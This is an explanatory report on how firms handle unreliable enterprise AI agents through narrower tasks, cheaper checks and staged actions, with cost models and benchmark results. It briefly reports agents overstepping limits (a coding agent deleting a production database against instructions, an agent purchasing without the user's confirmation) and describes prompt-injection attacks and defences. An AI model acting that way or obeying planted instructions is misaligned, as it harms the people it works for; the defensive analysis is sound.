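# Narrowing Tasks, Checking Output and Staging Actions When Enterprise AI Agents Fall Short on Reliability

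## What a reliability shortfall is, and three ways to respond

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as email, databases or a command line. A shop's agent, for example, can look up an order and send the refund, rather than just explain the refund policy as a chatbot would. Companies often plan for agents to work without an employee reading each result before it takes effect, then find that the agents fail too often or too unpredictably for that. A reliability shortfall is the gap between the reliability a deployment plan assumed and the reliability the agent delivers.

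Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on how a firm plans to use it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person approves its work, and still be unacceptable working on its own. A firm whose agent falls short can therefore change the plan as well as the model. It can narrow the agent's task, make its output easier to check, or have it prepare actions that take effect only after review.

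Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to answer refund requests. When a customer writes that a jacket arrived torn, the agent reads the message, finds the order, confirms who the customer is, checks the request against the refund policy, works out the amount, sends the money and writes a reply. Most of these seven steps can lose the retailer money or a customer if the agent gets them wrong.

### Why small error rates grow

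Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability is how consistently and predictably it does the task correctly. A demonstration mostly shows capability. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made an unauthorized purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated both agents as capable.

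Agents fall short partly because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that every step succeeds is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is about 70% for the seven steps of a refund, 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. To finish a twenty-step task without error 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

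Real errors are less neat than this, partly because they cluster. An agent that misreads a confusing message will probably get several later steps wrong too, while a clear message causes no errors. Clustering raises the share of flawless runs because the same number of failed steps is concentrated in fewer runs. Suppose each step in a ten-step task fails 5% of the time. If the failures always occurred together, 95% of runs would be flawless, but if no two ever fell in the same run, only 50% would be. A per-step error rate is therefore consistent with a wide range of results, and finding the actual share of flawless runs requires measuring whole tasks.

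Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. An agent that notices and fixes half of them has an effective success rate of 97.5% per step, which raises its chance of completing a ten-step task from 60% to 78%. But the agent needs a signal that it has made a mistake while it can still fix it. A programming agent gets an error message when its code fails to run, but a refund agent that has refunded the wrong jacket may get no signal.

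Errors can also cluster across customers, which is worse for the retailer. If the agent misinterprets a new clause in the policy, it will repeat the mistake on every request the clause covers.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run an agent several times on one task report two scores. Pass@k is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. At p = 0.9 and five tries, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%.

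The more generous score is appropriate when one success is enough and someone can recognize it, as in a search for a mathematical proof. The refund agent gets one try per customer, and the retailer wants it to handle the fiftieth torn jacket the same way as the first, so pass^k is closer to what the retailer needs to know.

Average accuracy can hide this. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on every request, while another always succeeds on nine kinds of request and always fails on a tenth, equally common kind. Both are right 90% of the time, but over five tries the first agent's pass^5 is 59% and the second's is 90%. The retailer can fix the second agent's problem by sending the tenth kind of request to a person, but no such rule would help with the first.

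### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most thorough attempt to separate these properties in a study that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the share p of runs that succeed on each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the metric deliberately ignores accuracy. A task that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in four out of five scores only 0.36. Other consistency metrics compare the mix of actions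 the agent takes in each run, their order, and how much time and money the agent uses.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The formula divides accuracy under disturbed conditions by accuracy under normal conditions and caps the result at 1. The group made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats and tool names, and rewrote each instruction in five equivalent ways.

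Predictability concerns the agent's confidence, which the researchers asked it to rate after each task. It has two parts that are easy to confuse:

- Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.
- Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks the agent got right from those it got wrong. The researchers pair every success with every failure and count the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

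An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for picking out the refunds a clerk should see. If an agent instead reports 40% whenever it is right and 30% whenever it is wrong, it has poor calibration but perfect discrimination. The retailer could use past results to set a cut-off of 35% for this second agent.

The study defines safety narrowly, as how much harm failures do. To score it, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a rule violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score. For predictability, they use the Brier score, a standard measure that combines calibration and discrimination. They leave safety out of the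 average because a high overall score could hide a rare catastrophe.

They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at every task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds, booking changes and cancellations.

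Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more between runs. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This is a problem for agents that take instructions from customers, who may phrase the same request in different ways.

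Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. A firm that plans to have its agent flag its own doubtful cases should therefore test discrimination on its own tasks, even if the model is well calibrated. Rule violations fell sharply in recent models, and severe ones were rare. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

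The size of these results is uncertain. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The τ-bench results use only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because other researchers found errors in the rest, so a single task changes a model's accuracy by almost four percentage points. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. An AI model judged the safety violations. The choice and weighting of metrics are subjective, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The distinction between accuracy and reliability still holds despite these limits, but "small improvements" describes only two benchmarks up to the middle of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

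### Where agents stood in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes a model's capability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, researchers time people on a set of tasks and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to those times (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers proposed the measure in March 2025, when the horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

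That is an enormous gain in capability, but the figure is for 50% success, so it is little help in judging which tasks a firm could leave unattended. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 at four hours. The horizon estimates are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the speed of improvement was robust, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

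Workplace tasks also differ from benchmark tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences: software can score every benchmark task automatically, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Refund tasks, by contrast, do penalize mistakes. Agents accordingly score lower inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam calculates from such company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The comparison with METR's results is rough, partly because specialists finish tasks much faster than the generally skilled people METR times. Naam argues, however, that the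 gap is too large for this to explain.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more useful to a firm than any of the averages, because success rates for the same set of agents differed by a factor of three depending on the job. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

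Two other November results also show agents falling short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Progress has been fast, but most projects still fall below the professional standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

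Models can be unreliable even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. Given four tries, they could solve every family at least once. These percentages do not carry over to tasks such as refunds, because the test used questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and none of the questions required an agent to use tools. The results do show that the strongest models of late 2026 still failed at times on easy questions they were able to solve.

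### What each response changes

A firm can compare the three responses by asking what each does to its expected loss, the average cost of the agent's errors over a period. Some errors come to light and others never do, and the two usually cost different amounts:

expected loss = number of errors × (share caught × harm per caught error + share missed × harm per missed error)

The share of errors caught is the detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer's agent handles 1,000 requests a week and gets 5% of them wrong. Each morning a clerk checks one in five of the previous day's payments and finds every error among them. A missed error costs $60. A caught one still costs $40, because the retailer has already paid the money and must try to recover it. The weekly loss is 10 × $40 for caught errors plus 40 × $60 for missed ones, or $2,800.

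Scope restriction means limiting the agent's tasks, steps, data, tools or permissions. The retailer might let the agent handle only undisputed returns of unworn goods, which are 750 of the 1,000 requests, and find that it gets 2% of those wrong. This restriction mainly changes how often errors occur. A cap on the amount the agent may pay would also limit the harm of each error.

Making output easier to check helps the firm catch more errors. If the agent attaches the order line, the customer's photograph and the policy clause it relied on, the clerk no longer has to search for them. That lowers the verification cost, meaning the time and money needed to find out whether a piece of work is correct, and the clerk might be able to check four payments in five.

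Staging means holding an action as a draft, preview or proposed change until something releases it. The agent fills in the refund, but the money moves only after the clerk's morning check. The agent makes as many errors as before and the clerk finds as many, but staging reduces the harm they do because each error found now costs perhaps $5 to correct.

| Arrangement | Errors per week | Errors caught | Weekly loss |
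|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50 | 10 | $2,800 |
| Narrower task | 15 | 3 | $840 |
| Cheaper checks | 50 | 40 | $2,200 |
| Staging | 50 | 10 | $2,450 |
| Cheaper checks and staging | 50 | 40 | $800 |
| All three | 15 | 12 | $240 |

Cheaper checks alone save $600 and staging alone saves $350, but together they save $2,000, because staging helps little unless someone catches errors while the action is still a draft. The narrower task looks like good value partly because the loss column leaves out the cost of handling the 250 requests that now go back to staff.

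The column leaves out the clerk's time as well. Checking four payments in five instead of one in five adds 600 checks a week. Without staging, each extra check saves an average of $1, which covers two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. With staging, it saves $2.75, which covers five and a half minutes. If the clerk needs more time than the savings cover to tell whether a refund is right, the retailer loses money on the extra checks.

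## When checking an agent's work costs less than doing it

A firm that doesn't trust an agent to work alone can check its output or have a person do the task instead. Checking is worthwhile only if it beats both doing the task by hand and leaving the agent unchecked. That depends on how often the agent succeeds, how long a check takes, what share of errors the check finds, how much it costs to redo failed work, and how much the firm loses when an error gets through.

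### The break-even calculation

Write p for the agent's success rate, H for the time the task takes by hand, V for the time a check takes, d for the detection rate and L for the loss from an error that gets through. All the costs, including L, are in minutes of staff time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the agent costs nothing to run, people make no errors, a check never rejects good work, and a person redoes from scratch whatever fails the check. The average cost per task is then:

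- by hand: H
- delegating unchecked: (1 − p)L
- delegating with a check: V + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Suppose the retailer's clerk needs 60 minutes to prepare a claim against a supplier for a batch of faulty jackets. The agent gets 80% of these claims right, and a 10-minute check finds 90% of its errors. Out of 100 claims, the agent gets 20 wrong, and the clerk finds 18 of those. Checking all 100 takes 1,000 minutes and redoing the 18 takes 1,080, which averages 20.8 minutes per claim. The two missed errors add 0.02L per claim. The total per claim is therefore 20.8 + 0.02L minutes with checking, 0.2L without checking, and 60 if the clerk does the work by hand.

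Checked and unchecked delegation cost the same when L is about 116 minutes, and checked delegation costs the same as hand work when L is 1,960 minutes. At a wage of $30 an hour, those limits are about $58 and $980. The retailer should let the agent send claims unchecked if a wrong claim costs less than $58, have the agent's claims checked if it costs between $58 and $980, and have the clerk prepare claims by hand if it costs more.

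A check can be quicker than doing the work and still not be worth making. The best case for checking is where the two alternatives tie, at L = 300, because on either side one of them gets cheaper relative to checking. If checking doesn't win there, it doesn't win anywhere. Working through the algebra gives a simple condition:

V < p × d × H

In the example the right-hand side is 43 minutes. A 50-minute check would never pay, even though the task takes an hour.

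### What moves the limits

Changing one term at a time shows which improvements matter most.

| Change to the example | Cost of checked delegation, in minutes | Checking is best when L is between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 + 0.02L | 116 and 1,960 |
| Check takes 5 minutes | 15.8 + 0.02L | 88 and 2,210 |
| Agent is right 95% of the time | 12.7 + 0.005L | 282 and 9,460 |
| Check finds 99% of errors | 21.9 + 0.002L | 111 and 19,060 |
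| Check finds 14% of errors | 11.7 + 0.172L | never |

Halving the checking time hardly moves the upper limit. When errors are that expensive, most of the cost comes from errors the clerk misses, and a faster check misses as many. Raising the detection rate to 99% cuts missed errors from 20 per thousand claims to two, so the limit rises almost tenfold. Narrowing the agent's task instead, to claims it gets right 95% of the time, cuts missed errors to five per thousand. Narrowing the task also raises the lower limit, because a more accurate agent can work unchecked when errors cost more.

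A clerk who skims and finds only 14% of errors adds 10 minutes to every claim and still lets through about 17 of every 20 errors. The retailer would do better to leave the agent unchecked when L is below 300 minutes and have the clerk do the work when L is above that. A 10-minute check that finds 21% of the errors or fewer is not useful, whatever the stakes.

Finding more errors usually takes longer. Suppose a check that catches 99% of errors takes 40 minutes instead of 10. This slower check is better than the faster one once L passes about 1,730 minutes, and better than working by hand until L reaches 4,060. A clerk should therefore spend longer checking claims where a mistake would be expensive.

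The answer also depends on the simplifying assumptions. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of good claims, and the clerk redoes them, the range in which checking is best shrinks to between 142 and 1,720 minutes. Human error has a much larger effect, and it widens the range. If the clerk gets 2% of hand-prepared claims wrong, the upper limit rises to about 10,900 minutes. If the clerk gets more than about 2.4% wrong, there is no upper limit, because checked delegation then lets through fewer errors than working by hand. A firm that plans to keep its riskiest work away from agents should first find out how often its own staff get that work wrong.

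### What studies have measured

Few studies report all of these quantities. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on realistic professional tasks, reports nearly all of them. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes, by the experts' own estimates, and reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its output about 90 times faster than an expert, and graders preferred that output to the expert's work 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every output and redoes from scratch the 61% that fall short, the process is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the process is slower than working without the model.

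These figures fit the condition above. With perfect detection, using an agent and checking its output saves time when the success rate exceeds the time to produce and review an output divided by the time to do the task. That ratio is about 28% here. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would do better, but review time limits the gain. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same data that an expert who reviews everything can work at most 3.6 times faster with GPT-5, even if every output is acceptable.

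The 1.12 figure can understate the benefit of using GPT-5, because a professional might well use an output that is slightly worse than an expert's. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's failures, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". The figure can also overstate the benefit, because the calculation assumes perfect review and leaves out L, although the experts rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic.

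Lijo also works out L directly for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in errors gives a break-even loss of about 47 minutes. For consultants who had GPT-4 without the training, it was 49 minutes. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less time than that. The experiment also shows that assuming error-free hand work is convenient but unrealistic, since the consultants without AI were wrong 15.5% of the time.

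### How long to check

A reviewer can usually choose how long to look. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory, in which a check of V minutes finds an error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds less than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when another minute costs more than it saves. The best checking time is

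V = κ × ln[(1 − p)(L − H) / κ]

and it is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose L is 600 minutes in the supplier example. A 10-minute check that finds 90% of errors implies that κ is about 4.3 minutes. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the clerk should spend about 14 minutes on each claim. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the clerk should spend about four. In both cases 0.8% of claims go out with an error.

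So a more accurate agent saves the clerk time, but the supplier receives just as many wrong claims. Greater accuracy improves quality only when the agent's own error rate falls below 0.8%, at which point the clerk should stop checking. An easier check, by contrast, reduces the number of errors that get through as long as the agent still needs checking. The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the share of errors getting through changed somewhat with the agent's accuracy.

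### Why small differences change everything

These calculations treat the firm as one decision-maker that bears every cost. In practice an employee often decides whether to use the agent and how carefully to check it, while the employer bears most of the loss. This is the situation that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model. Their worker chooses a share x of tasks to delegate and an amount of effort s to spend checking the delegated ones. A task can succeed because the worker did it correctly, because the AI did, or because the worker caught the AI's error and then redid the task correctly. The chance of success is

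(1 − x)p_w + x p_a + x(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

where p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the detection rate at effort s. The worker gains from success, loses from failure, and pays for the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work.

For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight line in x, so it is highest at one end, and the worker does best by delegating either every task or none. A tiny change in skill, accuracy or stakes can reverse the slope and switch the worker from one to the other. In the supplier example, checked delegation comes to 59.8 minutes per claim when L is 1,950, so the clerk delegates everything. When L is 1,970, it comes to 60.2 minutes, so the clerk delegates nothing. The difference is less than half a minute per claim, but the share of claims sent out with an error drops from 2% to zero.

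In Huang and colleagues' model, moving from unchecked to checked delegation is less abrupt than the other changes, because a worker who already delegates everything can increase checking gradually from zero. It becomes a jump when checks come in a fixed size, like the 10-minute check in the example. The other jumps also become less abrupt if delegation gets harder as the worker hands over more. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the square of x, some workers delegate only part of their work.

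In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer switched sharply from checking nothing to checking everything as the error rate rose. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs that each contained nine figures, at most one of them wrong. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so a full check saved time on average whenever more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews. It checked nothing in three in four reviews at an error rate of 2%, and everything in every review at 10% and above.

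Near a switch like this, a wrong belief about the agent's accuracy wastes a lot of time. When 30% of briefs contained an error but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with errors. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no briefs went out with errors. By the times assigned to checking and errors, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. The experiment tested one AI model with these times written into its instructions, so it is not evidence about how people behave.

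### When the employee's best choice harms the employer

Suppose a wrong claim loses the retailer money and goodwill worth 3,000 minutes, but the clerk spends only 100 minutes on apologies and paperwork.

| Option | Cost to the clerk, in minutes | Cost to the retailer, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 60 |
| Delegating unchecked | 20 | 600 |
| Delegating with a check | 22.8 | 80.8 |

The option that is best for the clerk is the worst one for the retailer, and this can happen even if the clerk is neither lazy nor too trusting. In the basic model of Huang and colleagues, workers know exactly how accurate the AI is. They prove that if the employer has more at stake than the worker, relative to the cost of effort, AI helps the employer only when the worker is good enough at finding errors. Workers below that threshold either keep doing the task by hand, which changes nothing, or delegate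 in a way that leaves the employer worse off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is rational even for a programmer who means to be careful.

A better agent can make this worse. If the agent in the supplier example were right 72% of the time, the clerk would narrowly prefer to check, and the retailer would lose about 109 minutes per claim. At 73%, the clerk would stop checking, and the retailer would lose 810 minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues find a related effect in their model, where a more capable AI makes workers who are poor at finding errors less likely to do the job themselves. Even getting better at checking can backfire if a worker improves enough to give up doing the job by hand but not enough to protect the employer.

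An employer can give the employee a larger stake in the result or, where it can observe checking, reward the checking itself. Both remedies work in the model, though the size of the effect varies from worker to worker.

All of this is theory. Huang and colleagues use a radiology dataset to show how a firm could estimate the model's terms, but they present the exercise as an illustration. They take one clinician and 38 cases, and count a case as correct only if the diagnosis matches the experts' on all 14 conditions. Their success rates correspond to 17 correct cases for the clinician alone, 14 for the AI alone and 15 for the clinician with the AI. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI than without it. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but this estimate rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI.

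### How many actions to leave unreviewed

An agent that takes thousands of small actions raises a slightly different question, which is what share of them people should review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a formula for it. Let a be the share of actions the agent takes without review, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action when nearly everything else gets a review. The average cost per action is

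T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The term β describes how errors build on one another. The book's example is a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent then places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. An early review would have stopped most of them, so each unreviewed order is more dangerous when the others also go unreviewed.

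If β were zero, the cost would be a straight line and the firm should review everything or nothing, for the same reason that the worker in the previous model delegates all tasks or none. With a positive β the cost curves upward, and it is lowest at

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

as long as that lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a review costs $1 and β is 1.5. If the expected harm is $0.30 per action, the firm should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is $0.80 it should leave 8%, and if the harm is $1 or more it should review everything. (The book gives the 78% result for harm of a third of the review cost, but a third gives 67%.)

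The formula assumes that review prevents all harm. If reviewers catch only a share d of it, and the errors they miss don't spread, the numerator becomes c_r − dh. In the case where harm is $0.80, catching only half of it raises the share of actions that can justifiably go unreviewed from 8% to 25%. The share rises because the reviews are worth less, not because the agent is safer.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters, so a firm shouldn't take a percentage from it. The model does imply that the right share of actions to review depends on the type of action. A single review rate for everything an agent does will therefore be too high for some actions and too low for others.

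### Whether checking stays tied to human time

A firm that works out its break-even today may wonder whether the answer will last. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking is

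wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. They count the waiting as a cost because somebody remains responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Experienced people can judge sooner, but their wages are higher and may rise faster than their speed.

As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of these tasks anyway, especially when someone else bears the losses. They also expect fewer people to be capable of checking, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents now take over.

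This argument assumes that checking takes human time, which Catalini and colleagues make true partly by definition. When a machine can carry out a check, such as running a standard test on a piece of code, they reclassify the check as execution. How much of the argument holds therefore depends on how much checking is left for people.

In mathematics and some kinds of software, checking an agent's work already takes much less effort than before. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that nobody needs to trust an AI model that writes such proofs, because a working checker will reject the wrong ones. A faulty proof can only waste time. Researchers used this approach in *Counting by the Book* (2026), a project to verify the counting of Alaska's ranked-choice elections. Claude Opus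 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra helped write the proofs, and software checked them. The researchers wrote or reviewed the major definitions and theorem statements themselves, because software can't check whether a correctly proved statement describes what the law requires. The amount people had to check no longer grew with the length of the proofs.

Most office work has no exact specification to check against. Software can still do some of the checking, sometimes by having one AI model check another. Catalini and colleagues allow for this in their model but warn that two AI models may share the same blind spots, so the checks look reassuring while errors get through. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes between reasons that checking is difficult. If the only reason is that nobody has invested in evaluation tools, the problem should ease as the tools improve. If checking takes expert judgment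 about causes or context, it will probably stay difficult for longer.

Another weakness of the cost formula is that it has no term for how often the agent is wrong. In the supplier example, raising the agent's success rate from 80% to 99% raises the lower limit for checking from 116 minutes to about 1,170, even if the check costs the same. It can therefore sometimes make sense for a firm to delegate tasks that are too expensive to check. The benefit of a better agent shrinks if the firm responds by giving it longer tasks, because agents fail more often on those.

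A firm can track its own costs, but some measures can mislead. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes dividing the combined cost of testing, review, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the code. This ratio rises when generation gets cheaper, even if checking costs the same, and falls when reviewers start approving work without reading it. Recording staff minutes per accepted task, along with the errors found later, would help the firm tell those cases apart. For the retailer, the minutes spent comparing amounts with order records should fall towards zero as software takes over that work, but staff may still need time to decide whether a photograph shows a manufacturing fault or a customer's accident.

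## Giving the agent a narrower task and fewer permissions

A retailer whose staff cannot check every refund can give the agent fewer chances to get one wrong. It can restrict which work reaches the agent and how the agent does it, as well as what the agent can see, change or spend. Each restriction prevents certain failures but also rules out some useful work.

### Limits on the work

The most basic way to narrow an agent's task is to limit which cases it accepts. In the earlier example, the retailer kept the agent to undisputed returns of unworn goods and sent the other 250 weekly requests to staff. The agent had made errors on 35 of those 250 requests (14%), which accounted for 70% of its 50 errors. The retailer avoids those errors, but staff must also handle the 215 requests that the agent would have handled correctly. The weekly loss falls by $1,960, or $7.84 for each request sent back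 to staff, which pays for nearly 16 minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. The limit saves money if clerks can settle these requests faster than that and rarely make mistakes.

Firms often set this boundary too broadly. In IT Brew's *How to keep an agent focused (and why that’s important)*, Michael Ni of the analyst firm Constellation Research recommends replacing a broad job such as "customer support" with a single decision. His example is deciding whether a customer who is due to renew but seems likely to leave qualifies for one of three approved offers. The firm then decides when the agent must pass a case to a person, and gives the agent only the information and tools it needs for that decision. For the retailer, "handle returns" might become "decide whether this unworn item qualifies for a full refund".

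A fixed sequence of steps prevents the agent from skipping a step or taking steps in the wrong order, such as paying before confirming who the customer is. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step but can't change the overall plan. A fixed sequence also makes an agent less flexible. A refund agent may get stuck when a customer decides halfway through to exchange the jacket instead.

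Fixing the sequence of steps shows which ones don't need an AI model, though it doesn't make any single step more reliable. Ordinary software can find the customer's order, confirm their identity, calculate the refund and send the money. The agent then only has to read the message, apply the policy and write the reply. If each of those three steps succeeds 95% of the time and the software makes no mistakes, the share of flawless refunds rises from 70% to 86%.

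Detailed instructions also limit how the agent works, but less strictly. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compares brief instructions with ones that specified file locations and data formats on 12 tasks. The specific instructions improved scores on most tasks, made no difference on several, and cost about the same to run.

A cap on steps stops an agent that is stuck in a loop and limits how much it can do before someone checks. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, found a small cluster of failed tasks in which an agent made more than 30 tool calls, sometimes in unproductive loops. But most failures involved about as many calls as successes did, so a cap would have prevented few of them. A tight cap can also interrupt good work. Two of the models in the study averaged 9 to 15 calls per task, depending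 on the platform, on fairly simple tasks. The retailer also has to decide what happens when an agent reaches the cap partway through a refund, because an agent that stops after sending the money but before writing the reply leaves the customer with an unexplained payment.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

An agent can't misuse data or tools it doesn't have. If the refund agent can open only the current customer's orders, a mistaken search won't reveal another customer's address. Such limits also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a customer's message. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a filter in which an AI model chose the tools for each task from the user's request. With GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, the filter cut the success rate of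 attacks from 25.2% to 4.2%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 79.0% to 72.4%.

Read-only access restricts the agent further, letting it look things up but change nothing. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues has an agent that writes bug reports for engineers and can't touch the live system. The more a job consists of making changes, the less of it a read-only agent can do. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen models read-only access in simulations of seven kinds of business, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, it stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

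A read-only refund agent could tell customers where their refund is and recommend a decision to a clerk, but it couldn't pay anyone. It could still do harm through what it writes, for example by promising a refund the policy doesn't allow. In the customer-service and travel simulations, attacks carried out through the text of the reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the restrictions and 41.0% without them.

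Caps on spending and volume limit the cost of errors rather than their number. A cap of $100 per refund stops a misplaced decimal point from turning $80 into $8,000, but it also sends every refund for a more expensive coat to a clerk. A daily cap limits the damage from an error that repeats, as when the agent misreads a policy clause. But it has to leave room for normal refunds, so it misses small losses that recur each day. If the agent normally pays out $9,000 a day and the cap is $12,000, a misread clause that adds 20 undeserved refunds of $60 costs $1,200 a day without reaching the cap. Refunds for a faulty batch of jackets, however, might reach it and hold up payments to customers who are owed money.

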